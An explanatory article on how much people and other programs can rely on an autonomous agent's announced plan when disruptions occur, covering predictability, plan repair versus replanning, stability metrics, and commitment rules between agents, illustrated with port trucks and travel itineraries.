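# How far others can rely on an autonomous agent's plan when something goes wrong

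## What it means to rely on another agent's plan

An autonomous agent is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal someone has set. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, and language models that book travel or edit software for a user. Such agents rarely work alone. Air traffic controllers, other drivers, human supervisors and other programs plan their own actions around what the agent is going to do, and this coordination becomes harder when a road closes, a radio link fails or a software tool stops working.

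Suppose that a crane at a container port lifts containers off a ship and sets each one on a driverless truck. One truck has a plan, meaning a set of actions, at least partly in order, that it is going to carry out. It will leave the depot at 10:05, take the east road, stop under crane 4 at 10:20, take on a container and drive to the rail yard. The crane operator knows only about the arrival at 10:20 and has arranged the unloading around it. The arrival is the announced plan, the part of the plan that others know and may act on. The operator and the software that schedules the crane's next lifts are relying parties, because both fit their own actions to the announced plan. At 10:10 another vehicle spills its load across the east road. This is a disruption, an unexpected change that makes part of a plan impossible, unsafe or pointless.

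The truck could now sensibly wait for the road to clear, take the west road and arrive at 10:40, or give up the job and return to the depot. The operator could probably manage with any of these, but needs to know which one the truck will choose, because they would prepare differently for a twenty-minute wait than for a truck that never comes.

Relying too heavily on another agent's plan can sharply reduce productivity. *Direct handling between vessels and trucks* (Nellen, Kastner and Jahn, 2025) simulated a terminal with twelve quay cranes where some containers went straight between ship and truck, without a stop in the storage yard. The paper modelled road trucks, did not indicate that they were driverless, and had only preliminary evidence that the model matches a real port. If a truck is late, a crane unloading a container directly has nowhere to put it down. Trucks reached the gate 12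 to 16 minutes before their lift, and that slack absorbed delays averaging five minutes almost completely. When delays averaged fifteen minutes, crane productivity fell by 22%, to 22.2 moves an hour, with 40% of containers going directly and half the trucks late. Even with 10% direct handling and 30% of trucks late, the loss exceeded 5%, which is more than terminals commonly accept.

### Four properties that people call reliability

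Someone who calls the truck "reliable" may mean that it reaches its goal (success), or that it does the same thing on every run from the same starting point (repeatability). They may also mean plan adherence, which is how far its actions match the announced plan. Or they may mean predictability: how well a relying party, with the information it has, can foresee what the truck will do. Success, repeatability and adherence are facts about the agent's record. Predictability depends on the observer as well, so the same truck can be predictable to its dispatcher and baffling to the crane operator. (The word does not refer here to plan stability, which is how little a revised plan differs from the old one, or to the calibrated confidence that some researchers measure in language models.)

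A delivery robot that stops at every obstacle and stays there hardly ever delivers anything in a busy street. Its behaviour is perfectly repeatable, and anyone who has watched it for an hour can predict what it will do. Whether it adheres to its plan depends on what its owner announced. The robot breaks the plan daily if the owner announced "parcel at your door by noon", but keeps it every time if the announcement was "drives towards your door and stops if anything is in the way". An owner can therefore raise adherence by announcing less, without changing the robot, so a figure for adherence means little unless we know how much the announcement ruled out.

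A courier who always arrives on time, but never by the route she announced, has perfect success and zero adherence to the route. The customer loses nothing, because he planned only around the arrival time, but a colleague who arranged to hand her a second parcel halfway along the route is left waiting. If the town has only two routes, however, a colleague who knows her habit can predict that she will take the other one and meet her there every time, even though she never follows her announced plan.

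The last case is a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose it searches millions of possible delivery schedules and returns the cheapest. Two runs on the same orders produce the same schedule, but changing a single order may produce an entirely different one. A dispatcher can't predict the new schedule without running a copy of the program on the same inputs, and the copy has to finish before the original acts. Engineers can easily test repeatability in a laboratory, but the result is weak evidence of predictability, particularly during disruptions, when the inputs are new almost by definition.

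### Predictability as a conditional probability

For a relying party the useful quantity is

$$P(A \mid d, I)$$

where $A$ is the event that the agent acts as announced, $d$ is the kind of disruption that has occurred (with "none" as one of the kinds), and $I$ is what the observer knows. In the port, $A$ might be "the truck stands under crane 4 within five minutes of 10:20", $d$ a blocked road, and $I$ the timetable plus whatever messages have reached the operator's cab. The courier with two routes scores zero on this measure although her colleague can foresee her, so it is really a measure of how much the announcement is worth. A fuller account would also give the probability of each thing the agent might do instead.

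An invented example shows why the condition $d$ is needed. Truck A keeps to its announced plan 99% of the time on the 95% of days without a disruption, and 40% of the time on disrupted days. Overall, it keeps to its plan about 96% of the time (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40). Truck B keeps to its plan slightly less often than Truck A on ordinary days, but twice as often on disrupted days.

| | Truck A | Truck B |
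|---|---|---|
| Adherence on ordinary days | 99% | 97% |
| Adherence on disrupted days | 40% | 80% |
| Average if 5% of days bring a disruption | 96% | 96% |
| Average if 20% of days bring a disruption | 87% | 94% |

Nobody could tell the two trucks apart by their averages over the usual mix of days, but the crane operator should still treat them differently. Suppose a missing truck leaves the crane idle for 20 minutes, while switching to other work beforehand loses 5. If p is the probability that the truck keeps to its plan, waiting makes sense only when (1 − p) × 20 is less than 5, so p must be above 75%. On a disrupted day, waiting for truck A loses 12 minutes on average and waiting for truck B loses 4, so the operator should wait for B but switch to other work instead of waiting for A. An operator who knows only the 96% figure will wait for both. So will one who has the whole table but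 hasn't heard about the blocked road, which is one reason prompt notice matters so much.

Disruptions also tend to hit many agents at once. Suppose ten trucks like A serve the crane, and any disruption affects all of them for the day. If each truck independently broke its plan 4% of the time, at least half of them would do so on the same day about once in 50,000 days. With the actual split between good and bad days, and trucks independent only within a given day, this happens about once in 24 days. In simulations by Nellen and colleagues, cranes lost a fifth of their output when half the trucks ran late.

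The 40% is also the hardest number in the table to measure. Two hundred working days would include only about ten disrupted ones. If a truck kept to its plan on four of those ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 12% to 74%. Separate estimates for blocked roads and lost radio links would each rely on even fewer days.

### Why plans coordinate people

People change their minds when they learn something new, so it isn't obvious why anyone should rely on an announcement about the future. The philosopher Donald Davidson put forward the view that an intention is a person's best judgement so far, which does not bind them once the facts look different. On that view, others can rely on an intention only as far as they can guess what the person will learn next.

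Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of plans, and plans as commitments that resist reconsideration. His article *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for making plans. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some matters in advance, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans are usually partial. A man who intends to fly home on Sunday need not yet know how he will get to the airport, and his wife can already plan to meet him. This works only if people's default is not to reconsider their plans.

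Bratman holds that whether someone should reconsider a plan depends on what they learn. They have to reconsider if they come to believe the planned action is impossible, but they normally have no cause to if they find another reason in its favour. Other news, such as a rise in the price of theatre tickets, weakens the case for the plan without destroying it. People mostly respond to such news out of habit, because deliberating every time about whether to deliberate would be unworkable. These habits also affect what others do. If you and I agree to meet for lunch and I know that you seldom drop such appointments, I will go further out of my way to keep ours.

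I can rely on your plan to come without being certain that you will. Philosophers disagree about whether coordinating around a person's intention requires believing that the person will carry it out. *Planning on a prior intention* argues that it involves reliance, which is weaker than belief. This seems right for a crane operator, who can schedule a lift around a truck's planned arrival and still keep a second job ready in case the truck doesn't come.

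The hard case for Bratman's account is when dropping the plan would obviously be better, even after counting the trouble of rethinking. He holds that a reflective person should then reconsider, unless she has reason to distrust her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the worry behind this. A habit that works well in the long run may lead someone to do what is plainly worse today, and it is awkward to call that rational. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an artificial agent can set this worry aside and build in whichever strategy of reconsideration works best over the long run, possibly one that keeps to a plan when leaving it would clearly be better. He had already sketched such an agent with David Israel and Martha Pollack in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A built-in strategy may help people who rely on the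 agent, since they can learn a fixed policy in a way that they cannot learn a stranger's habits.

But stability does not help when the road is blocked, because the truck cannot be under the crane at 10:20 no matter how committed the agent is to its plan. The operator then needs to be told that the plan is off and what will replace it.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) puts this duty to give notice near the centre of its account. It lists four requirements for people who act together: an agreement, often tacit, to work together; mutual predictability; the ability to redirect one another; and common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. Mutual predictability is required because, in closely linked work, people can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what others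 will do. Each party must be able to predict the other. If the crane is behind schedule and the truck's software cannot foresee that, the truck will arrive on time and block the lane.

Members of skilled teams become predictable to one another through long experience. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that organisations with high staff turnover, which lack that experience, make up for it with explicit procedures. An autonomous agent that meets a new relying party every few minutes is presumably more like these organisations.

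The agreement also obliges anyone who drops out to signal it. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the hazard lights so that other drivers know his actions are less predictable than usual. Road users count as parties to such an agreement even though each cares only about their own safe journey. Bratman's notion of acting together is stricter. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he points out that people who avoid colliding on a crowded pavement are not yet walking together, because they lack a shared intention. Most people who rely on a driverless vehicle are in the same position as those pedestrians, and cannot count on the mutual support that a shared intention would bring.

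The *Ten Challenges* paper also warns designers that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. An agent that finds a way round each disruption succeeds more often, but the people around it have a harder time knowing what it will do. The paper argues from experience, mostly in aviation, with no experiment of its own, and it does not establish how large the trade-off is. Its examples still support the warning. Pilots have wondered what their flight computers were doing and why, and automation has compensated for ice on a wing so quietly that the crew learned of the trouble only when the system was close to its limits.

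### Predictable motion and legible motion

An agent can also inform others through the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two things that roboticists had tended to run together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects from a robot whose goal the observer already knows. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion. The inferences run in opposite directions, from goal to path and from path to goal, and Bayes' rule connects them:

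$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(\text{path so far} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

In an example with invented numbers, a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the goal. The observer expects a straight reach, but learns almost nothing from its opening stretch. That movement might have probability 0.6 if the goal is the left cup and 0.5 if it is the right, which raises the probability of "left" from 50% to only 55%. A reach that swings out wide to the left is more surprising, but the observer learns more from it. It might have probability 0.10 if the goal is the left cup and 0.01 if it is the right, which raises the probability of "left" to 91%. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the conclusion that making a movement predictable can conflict with making its goal clear.

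In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could exaggerate its motion away from the expected path, and tested the results on novice users. People read the robot's intent significantly better within the limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the goal. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion also improved performance in a physical task that people and a robot did together.

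A disruption changes the kind of motion an observer needs. While the truck is on its way to crane 4 and the operator knows it, expected motion is enough. Once the truck turns off the east road, the operator no longer knows whether it is still going to the crane or is now going to the depot, and a route that makes this obvious early may be worth a slightly longer drive. It is an open question whether results from robots working near novice users carry over to trucks in a port. A radio message, where one can get through, would usually be a better way to tell the operator where the truck is going.

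## When to keep, repair or replace a disrupted plan

If the truck waits for the east road to clear, it keeps its plan. If it takes the west road and leaves the later steps as they were, it repairs the plan by changing only the damaged part. It can also replan, working out a new plan from its present position without trying to keep the old one. It may then find a better option, such as a container at crane 2, which is closer to the west road. But it may also drop arrangements that the blocked road didn't affect, and the operator of crane 4 and the rail yard staff would then have to find out which of their arrangements still hold.

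### Measuring how much a plan has changed

In automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions, plan stability means how close a new plan stays to the one it replaces. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, measured it by counting the actions that appear in the old plan but not in the new one, and adding those that appear in the new plan but not in the old:

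$$D = |\text{old} \setminus \text{new}| + |\text{new} \setminus \text{old}|$$

A smaller D means a more stable revision. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), the word "stability" was chosen by analogy with control theory.

Suppose the truck has four actions left: drive the east road, stop under crane 4, take on a container, and drive to the rail yard. Swapping the east road for the west road removes one action and adds one, so D is 2. A new plan that sends the truck by the west road to crane 2 and then to the storage yard replaces three of the four actions, so D is 6.

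Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, point out that this measure ignores order, so it treats "A then B" and "B then A" as the same plan. If a truck visited crane 7 before crane 4 instead of after it, the change would disrupt two operators' work but still score zero. Patrón and Birch propose finding the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, even if other actions come in between. They then count the actions in both plans that fall outside this sequence and divide by the plans' combined length. Swapping A and B then scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compare the states in which the two plans should end.

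Neither measure captures delay unless the planner includes times in the actions. If the truck waits twenty minutes for the road to clear, it still carries out every original action in the original order, but the crane stands idle in the meantime.

### What repair saves

Fox and colleagues built a repair method on the LPG planner and compared it with planning from scratch. Repair produced plans more efficiently and kept them closer to the originals. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites their figures for one family of test problems, where repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning 66.0%. Replanning sometimes kept only 15–20% of the original plan, and the advantage of repair grew with problem size.

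Replanning can change much of a plan even when the disruption is small. Most planning problems have many solutions of nearly equal quality, and a planner that isn't designed to favor the old plan returns whichever it finds first.

Repairing a plan doesn't always take less computation than replacing it. Tewari cites a proof by Nebel and Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes no less computation than planning from scratch, and that changing it as little as possible can be harder. A program that looks for the smallest change has to find a plan that works and also keep it close to the old one. Repair tends to be quick when the damage is local and a small change can fix it.

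### How often an agent should think again

An agent has to stop and reconsider its plan before it can repair or replace it. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should do so. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and vanish, and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The grid kept changing while an agent was thinking.

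The best level of commitment to a plan depended on how quickly the world changed. Bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. In a fast-changing world, bold agents fell behind the cautious ones because they kept heading for holes that had already disappeared.

These scores counted only the agent's own points. Nobody in the grid had planned around the agent's destination, so we can't tell from the experiments which agent would be easier to work with. In a busy port, a cautious truck might deliver more containers than a bold one but be harder for the crane operator to work with, because its destination would change several times an hour.

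### Similar plans can still break commitments

Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, separate three aims that a planner may have when the world changes. They call all three replanning, although the second is closer to repair:

- Restart: ignore the old plan and find any plan that works.
- Similarity: keep as many of the old actions as possible. Someone may have to tell other agents about each change, explain it to a supervisor, or check it again because the planner's model of the world is incomplete.
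- Commitments: protect the conditions that other agents are counting on, whichever actions bring them about. The planner may break a commitment, but pays a penalty for doing so.

Similarity seems a reasonable stand-in for commitments, since small changes to a plan should upset few people. Talamadupula and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports carried packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages fell off at random, and vehicles broke down and needed a tow-truck to take them to a garage. The 48 problems had between one and twelve packages each. The same planner solved them under each of the three aims, with a limit of 90 minutes per problem.

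Planning for similarity kept the new plans closest to the old ones, but it generally broke the most commitments, more than even restarting did. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions that changed may have been the ones other agents depended on, and that some of the actions that stayed no longer had the same effect because the world had changed.

In the truck example, swapping the east road for the west road gives a D of 2, and so does swapping crane 4 for crane 5. The choice of road doesn't matter to the operator of crane 4, but they lose a lift if the truck goes to crane 5.

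In this test, restarting was also orders of magnitude faster than planning for similarity, which seems to contradict Fox and colleagues. The results probably differ because the warehouse planner started its search from scratch whatever its aim, while a true repair method starts from the existing plan.

The warehouse result is limited because it comes from one planner and one invented setting. Talamadupula and colleagues counted as a commitment every case of a forklift holding a package, a package riding on a transport, a tow-truck towing a vehicle or a package reaching a packing station. They gave each the same penalty, whether or not another agent would really have suffered. Still, the result makes it hard to defend a low count of changed actions as evidence that the parties relying on a plan are safe. To protect those parties, an agent needs a record of who is relying on which parts of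 its plan.

### Freezing the near future

Factories use a simpler method that doesn't require such a record. Suppliers rely on the production schedule to know which parts to send, and workers rely on it to know which machines to set up. If planners revise it whenever an order comes in, a small change at the top can cause many changes further down, and suppliers stop trusting any of it. Planners therefore often freeze the nearest part of the schedule, so that changing it requires special permission, and leave the rest open to revision.

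Say a factory publishes eight weeks of production and freezes the first two. A customer who places a rush order on Monday gets a slot in week three at the earliest, even if a better schedule would fit the order in on Thursday. In return, a supplier who needs ten days to deliver can ship against the schedule without checking it every morning. The length of the freeze should depend on how long the people relying on the schedule need to prepare. Suppliers have to commit before the schedule is firm if the freeze is too short, but a freeze that is too long makes the factory slow to respond to customers, so it has to hold more stock in the meantime.

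The port terminal could use the same method by freezing each truck's crane assignment thirty minutes before the lift, so that an operator would know which assignments the software can still change.

Freezing a schedule only rules out voluntary changes. A broken machine still stops production, and planners then have to decide how to get back on schedule. One option is match-up scheduling, which changes the schedule for a limited time after a disruption and then rejoins the original at a chosen point. Tewari notes that operations researchers have proved this is the best response under certain conditions. It helps people who rely on the schedule, because any plans they made for after the rejoining point still hold.

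A freeze forbids changes inside the window and puts no penalty on changes outside it. Someone relying on the plan would often accept some changes if the gain were large enough, and a moderate penalty on changes would allow for that.

### Putting a price on changes

Tewari includes such a penalty in a mathematical model of an agent whose plan has just been disrupted. The paper is a theoretical preprint and reports no new experiments with deployed agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

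The plan has $n$ actions left, and the disruption damages a fraction $d$ of them, which Tewari calls the effective depth. The agent can repair the plan, replan or abandon the goal, and the payoffs are

$$U_{\text{repair}} = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n$$

$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n$$

$$U_{\text{abandon}} = W$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best plan still available. Replanning finds that plan with computing effort $c_P$. Repair takes effort $c_R(d)$ and produces a plan that falls short of the best by $\Delta(d)$, and both grow with the damage $d$. The distance between the old and new plans per action, as Fox and colleagues count it, is $\delta_R(d)$ for repair and $\delta_P$ for replanning. Each unit of that distance causes a loss of $\sigma$ to the people and machines that had arranged things around the old plan. Abandoning the goal, perhaps by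 handing the job to a human, is worth $W$.

Tewari's baseline has 30 actions left, $V = 40$ and $c_P = 3$. At depth 0.5, where the damage reaches half of the remaining actions, his formulas give these values:

| | Repair | Replan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the finished plan | 37.2 | 40.0 |
| Computing cost | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Distance from the old plan | 3.75 | 24 |
| Payoff if changes are free (σ = 0) | 34.6 | 37.0 |
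| Payoff at a price of 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 |

If changes are free, the agent should replan, because the better plan more than makes up for the slightly higher computing cost. At a price of 0.25 the 24 units of change cost 6, while repair pays less than 1, so repair wins. The two are equal at

$$\sigma^* = \frac{\Delta(d) + c_R(d) - c_P}{n\,(\delta_P - \delta_R(d))} = \frac{2.83 + 2.61 - 3}{30 \times (0.8 - 0.125)} \approx 0.12$$

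Above that price the agent should knowingly keep the worse plan, because switching would cost others more than the improvement is worth.

For any fixed penalty on changes, if a fresh plan is worth more than giving up, the best policy is to repair when the damage is shallower than a threshold and replan when it is deeper. With the baseline numbers, the threshold is about 0.32 when there is no penalty and about 0.65 when the penalty is 0.25. When the penalty is about 0.67 or higher, repair beats replanning however deep the damage is.

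The agent may not know the depth until it has inspected the damage, which takes time and computation. Tewari shows that inspection is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose the price is 0.25 and the depth is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. An agent that finds out first gains about 2.4 more on average than one that guesses. If the only possibilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the agent should replan either way, and inspecting would only delay telling everyone else.

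A high penalty for changing the plan can also make giving up look attractive. If abandoning the goal has a payoff of $W = 30$, it beats replanning in the baseline once the penalty passes about 0.29, so the agent should give up after severe enough damage. But $W$ leaves out the harm to others. A truck that never comes may be the worst change of all for the crane operator, and whoever sets $W$ would have to subtract that loss by hand.

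### How one broken step spreads

The depth depends on how the steps of the plan hang together. If a flight is cancelled, the traveller may also miss the train booked to meet it and the dinner at the other end. Tewari counts the broken action and every later action that depends on it, directly or through others. For one broken action, chosen at random, the average count is

$$1 + \frac{R}{n}$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs of actions in which one depends on the other.

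In a serial plan of twelve steps, where each step needs the one before, every pair of steps is dependent, so $R = 66$ and one broken step affects $1 + 66/12 = 6.5$ steps on average, including itself. If the same twelve steps form three independent chains of four, each chain has six dependent pairs, so $R = 18$ and one broken step affects $1 + 18/12 = 2.5$ steps on average.

This difference can determine whether the agent repairs or replans. Suppose the baseline cost curves also held for a twelve-step plan and changes carried no penalty, so that the threshold stayed at 0.32, or just under four steps. With the serial plan, the agent would replan if any of the first nine steps broke and repair if one of the last three did. With the three chains, it would replan only if the first step of a chain broke, and repair if any of the other nine steps did. A relying party could therefore expect much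 smaller changes from the agent with the parallel plan, although both agents follow the same policy.

These counts are upper bounds on the damage. If another flight lands at the same hour, the train and the dinner can go ahead as planned, and only one action needs to change. The formula covers only a single broken action. For several at once, Tewari gives only an upper limit.

### Repeated disruptions

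Disruptions often come one after another, and an agent that revised its plan after every small one would be exhausting to work with. Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions. The plan still works after each shock but fits the world less well, and the agent incurs a penalty for this mismatch in every period until it carries out a repair, replans or gives up. If every revision also carries a penalty, the agent should tolerate some mismatch before it acts, even though it would never choose its present plan if it could start afresh without penalty. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis.

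A two-period version shows how it works. Let a revision cost $\kappa$, let the mismatch cost $\theta$ per period, and let $p$ be the chance of a new shock before the second period. An agent that carries on pays $\theta$ now, and pays it again if no new shock arrives. If a shock does arrive, the agent is in the same position whether or not it revised earlier. So it should carry on as long as

$$\theta \leq \frac{\kappa}{2 - p}$$

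With a revision cost of 3 and no chance of a new shock, the agent should tolerate a mismatch of up to 1.5 per period. With a 50% chance of a shock, the limit rises to 2 because a revised plan is less likely to last. Tewari has not proved that this effect holds over an unlimited number of periods, but it appeared in 22 of the 25 sets of parameters he tried for that case.

Kinny and Georgeff found nearly the opposite, with cautious agents doing better in fast-changing worlds. But in their setting, an agent gains nothing by continuing towards a hole that has vanished, whereas Tewari's outdated plan still reaches its goal, though somewhat less efficiently. An agent in the real world will meet both kinds of change and probably shouldn't treat them alike.

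Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan a little more awkward, as repeated quick fixes do to software. This "patch debt" carries a penalty in every period until the agent replans. If the debt can grow large enough, the best policy is a run of repairs followed by a complete rebuild. A relying party who had seen five small repairs in a row would naturally expect a sixth, and would be unprepared for the rebuild unless the agent had told others how close it was. This pattern depends on repairs making the plan more awkward. A repair that tidied up the plan would reduce the debt, and the rebuild might never come.

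### If replanning cost nothing

Language models have made it cheap to produce a fresh plan, and Tewari asks what would happen if the cost fell to zero. He concludes that the only remaining reason to keep a plan would be that others depend on it. The argument needs five premises:

1. Repairing a damaged plan costs something, in computing or in the quality of the result, even when the damage is slight.
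2. Replanning costs nothing.
3. Replanning always finds the best plan available from the present state.
4. That plan is worth at least as much as giving up.
5. Nobody else loses anything when the plan changes.

If all five conditions hold, a fresh plan beats a repaired one after every disturbance, so the agent should always replan. It follows that if the first four hold and the agent still does better to keep its old plan, the change must leave someone worse off. In Bratman's terms, replanning that took no time or effort would save deliberation, but the need to coordinate would remain.

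In the baseline at depth 0.5, the price at which repair becomes worthwhile rises from 0.12 to about 0.27 when the cost of replanning falls from 3 to zero. If a designer had set the price at 0.25 when the cost was 3, the agent would then discard plans that it used to keep.

The logic holds, but some of the premises are doubtful. A language model may be able to make a small patch with almost no resources and no loss of quality, which breaks the first premise. Tewari accepts that an agent may then patch small damage even when nobody relies on the plan. Real planners also fail. If a planner uses no resources but fails 10% of the time, and failure leaves the agent with 20 instead of 40, the agent loses 2 on average per attempt, so an old plan that is known to work has value even when nobody else relies on it. If the planner's model of the world is incomplete, the agent may also have to test a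 new plan before trusting it, a check that Talamadupula and colleagues mention. This testing could be counted as part of replanning, but then replanning does use resources.

The weakest part of the model is the penalty for changing a plan, which Tewari assumes rather than derives from how relying parties behave. The designer has to choose a single number to represent the supervision, coordination and broken arrangements that a change involves. Other parties would presumably respond to that number by relying more heavily on an agent that seldom changes its plans, and each change would then do more harm. The model leaves this response out, and Tewari says that explaining the penalty would take a model with several agents.

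Applying the same penalty to every unit of change is also only an approximation. Tewari considers an alternative in which any revision incurs a fixed penalty for renewed approval, plus a little more for each changed action. The fixed part doesn't affect the choice between repair and replanning, because both incur it, but it makes the agent more inclined to keep a disrupted plan. The warehouse experiment points to a bigger problem, which is that some actions matter far more than others to the people or agents relying on the plan. Under a uniform penalty, changing a truck's road counts the same as changing its crane. Penalizing broken commitments would be closer to the penalty's purpose, if the agent knew what those commitments were.

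Tewari checked his results by running a separate program on 1.6 million cases of the basic model and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it isn't evidence that real plans, repairs and relying parties behave as the model assumes.

### A test on travel itineraries

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on trip-planning software. Each case began with an itinerary the traveller had already accepted. A flight, hotel or attraction then became unavailable, and the software had to produce a complete new itinerary that still met the original request, or recognise that none existed.

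They compared three methods. In replanning, a language model read the request and a constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying a set of rules, built a new itinerary without using the old one. Repair used no language model. It arranged the old itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks, replaced the smallest branch containing the failure, and moved up to a larger branch if that didn't work. In editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted individual items.

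The first set had 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 with a solution and 125 without. Replanning with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the three language models in this role, handled 97.0% correctly and repair handled 96.8%, a difference of one case. But replanning made about 6.6 changes per successful revision and kept 65% of the itinerary, while repair made 1.0 change and kept 93%. The gap was slightly wider on the 346 trips that both methods revised successfully, so it wasn't due to their succeeding on different trips. A friend who had planned to meet the traveller on the third day would much prefer repair, even though the success rates are almost the same.

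Yuan and colleagues then tried 200 solvable cases in which two or three things failed at once. Replanning with Gemini did best, at 93.0%, compared with 89.0% for repair. With the other two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, replanning reached 85.5% and 84.0%, so its advantage depended on having the strongest model. Repair still made far fewer changes (2.2 against 9.1) and kept more of the itinerary (87% against 57%).

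Tewari reads this as the switch his model predicts, from repair after shallow damage to replanning after deep damage, but the evidence is thin. Both methods succeeded on 167 of the 200 cases, only replanning on 19, and only repair on 11. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven among those 30 cases would occur by chance about one time in five. Yuan and colleagues also caution that their methods differ in more than how much of the plan they change, and that the groups of cases were not equally difficult. Tewari calls the match with his model qualitative and did not fit the model to the data.

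When repair failed on the compound cases, it often failed slowly. It usually finished in about two seconds, but in 12 of the 200 cases it was still searching when it reached the five-minute limit. People waiting for the new plan would have had no usable plan for those five minutes, so a repair method needs a deadline after which the agent tries something else.

Making a small change to a plan can take more computation than replanning. With Gemini, the editing method made about one change per successful revision after a single disruption, but used about 23,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per case, compared with about 1,400 for replanning. It also succeeded less often, at 87.8%. For an agent built that way, almost the only reason to prefer editing is that it changes less for the people who had planned around the trip.

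## Promising, withdrawing and undoing between agents

No matter how the truck revises its plan, the operator of crane 4 has already arranged work around the old one. The truck may owe the operator a warning, compensation, or help undoing arrangements that no longer make sense. Researchers who study interacting programs have been writing rules for warnings and compensation since about 1990. The rules for undoing come mostly from database engineering, where programmers had to decide what should happen when a transaction fails halfway.

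### The duty to tell the others

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts drivers who agree to travel as a convoy with drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through road signs and rules but aren't a team. Suppose the leader of a two-car convoy hears on the radio that the bridge ahead has closed. If acting together only meant that each driver intends to do his part, the leader could drop his intention because it had become impossible, and turn off without telling the other driver. A stricter rule could require both drivers to keep their intentions until both know that the trip is over, but then the leader would have to keep pursuing something he knows he can't do.

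Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had already worked on the case of a member who privately finds that the goal is reached or impossible. Their answer lets the member stop pursuing the goal but obliges him to tell the others. In the 1991 definition, a team is jointly committed to a goal p, for a reason q, under three conditions:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
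2. They mutually know that each of them wants p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that q no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each of them has p as a "weak achievement goal".

A group mutually believes something when every member believes it, believes that every other member believes it, and so on. A member has a weak achievement goal if he is still pursuing p, or if he has privately concluded that p is true, impossible or pointless and has made it his goal that the others should know. The convoy leader may therefore turn back, but he still has to try to tell the other driver. Likewise, if another truck has already collected the container, whoever finds out has to tell the operator, who may otherwise keep the crane waiting unnecessarily.

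Mutual belief is hard to establish over a radio link that may drop messages. If the truck reports the blocked road and hears nothing back, it can't tell whether the operator knows. If the operator acknowledges the report, the operator can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. The sender of each further message has the same doubt, so no finite number of messages can remove it completely. Designers usually accept one acknowledgement and add a rule for what each party does if it doesn't arrive.

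Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, raise a different objection. Rules of this kind cover the moment when an agent drops a goal, but give little guidance on how it should act before then. For example, they allow an agent to drop a goal it believes impossible, but leave unclear whether it may take a shortcut that carries a 5% risk of making the goal impossible. They also allow it to drop a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, which could excuse it for leaving its partners whenever it finds something slightly better to do. Prompt notice is much less useful to those partners if the agent withdraws often.

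Nick Jennings's *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* describes GRATE, a general framework for cooperation between agents that he applied to the industrial problems of managing electricity transport and diagnosing faults in a particle accelerator's controller. In 1995 he published experiments in the electricity setting that compared agents following explicit joint-intention rules with agents organised in other ways, and he reported that the rules helped. This result is encouraging for systems whose designer can build the duty to notify into every program, but it is limited evidence about agents with different owners, which may need a reason to keep their commitments.

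### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that either party may leave at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A prohibitive penalty makes the contract binding in practice, and a penalty of zero leaves the parties uncommitted.

The parties could instead list the events that excuse them, but Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with this. Nobody can foresee every relevant event, the list soon becomes unmanageable because it has to cover combinations of events, and an event may be visible to only one party. A haulier, for example, could claim a breakdown that never happened. With an exit penalty, the haulier pays to withdraw and doesn't have to prove anything.

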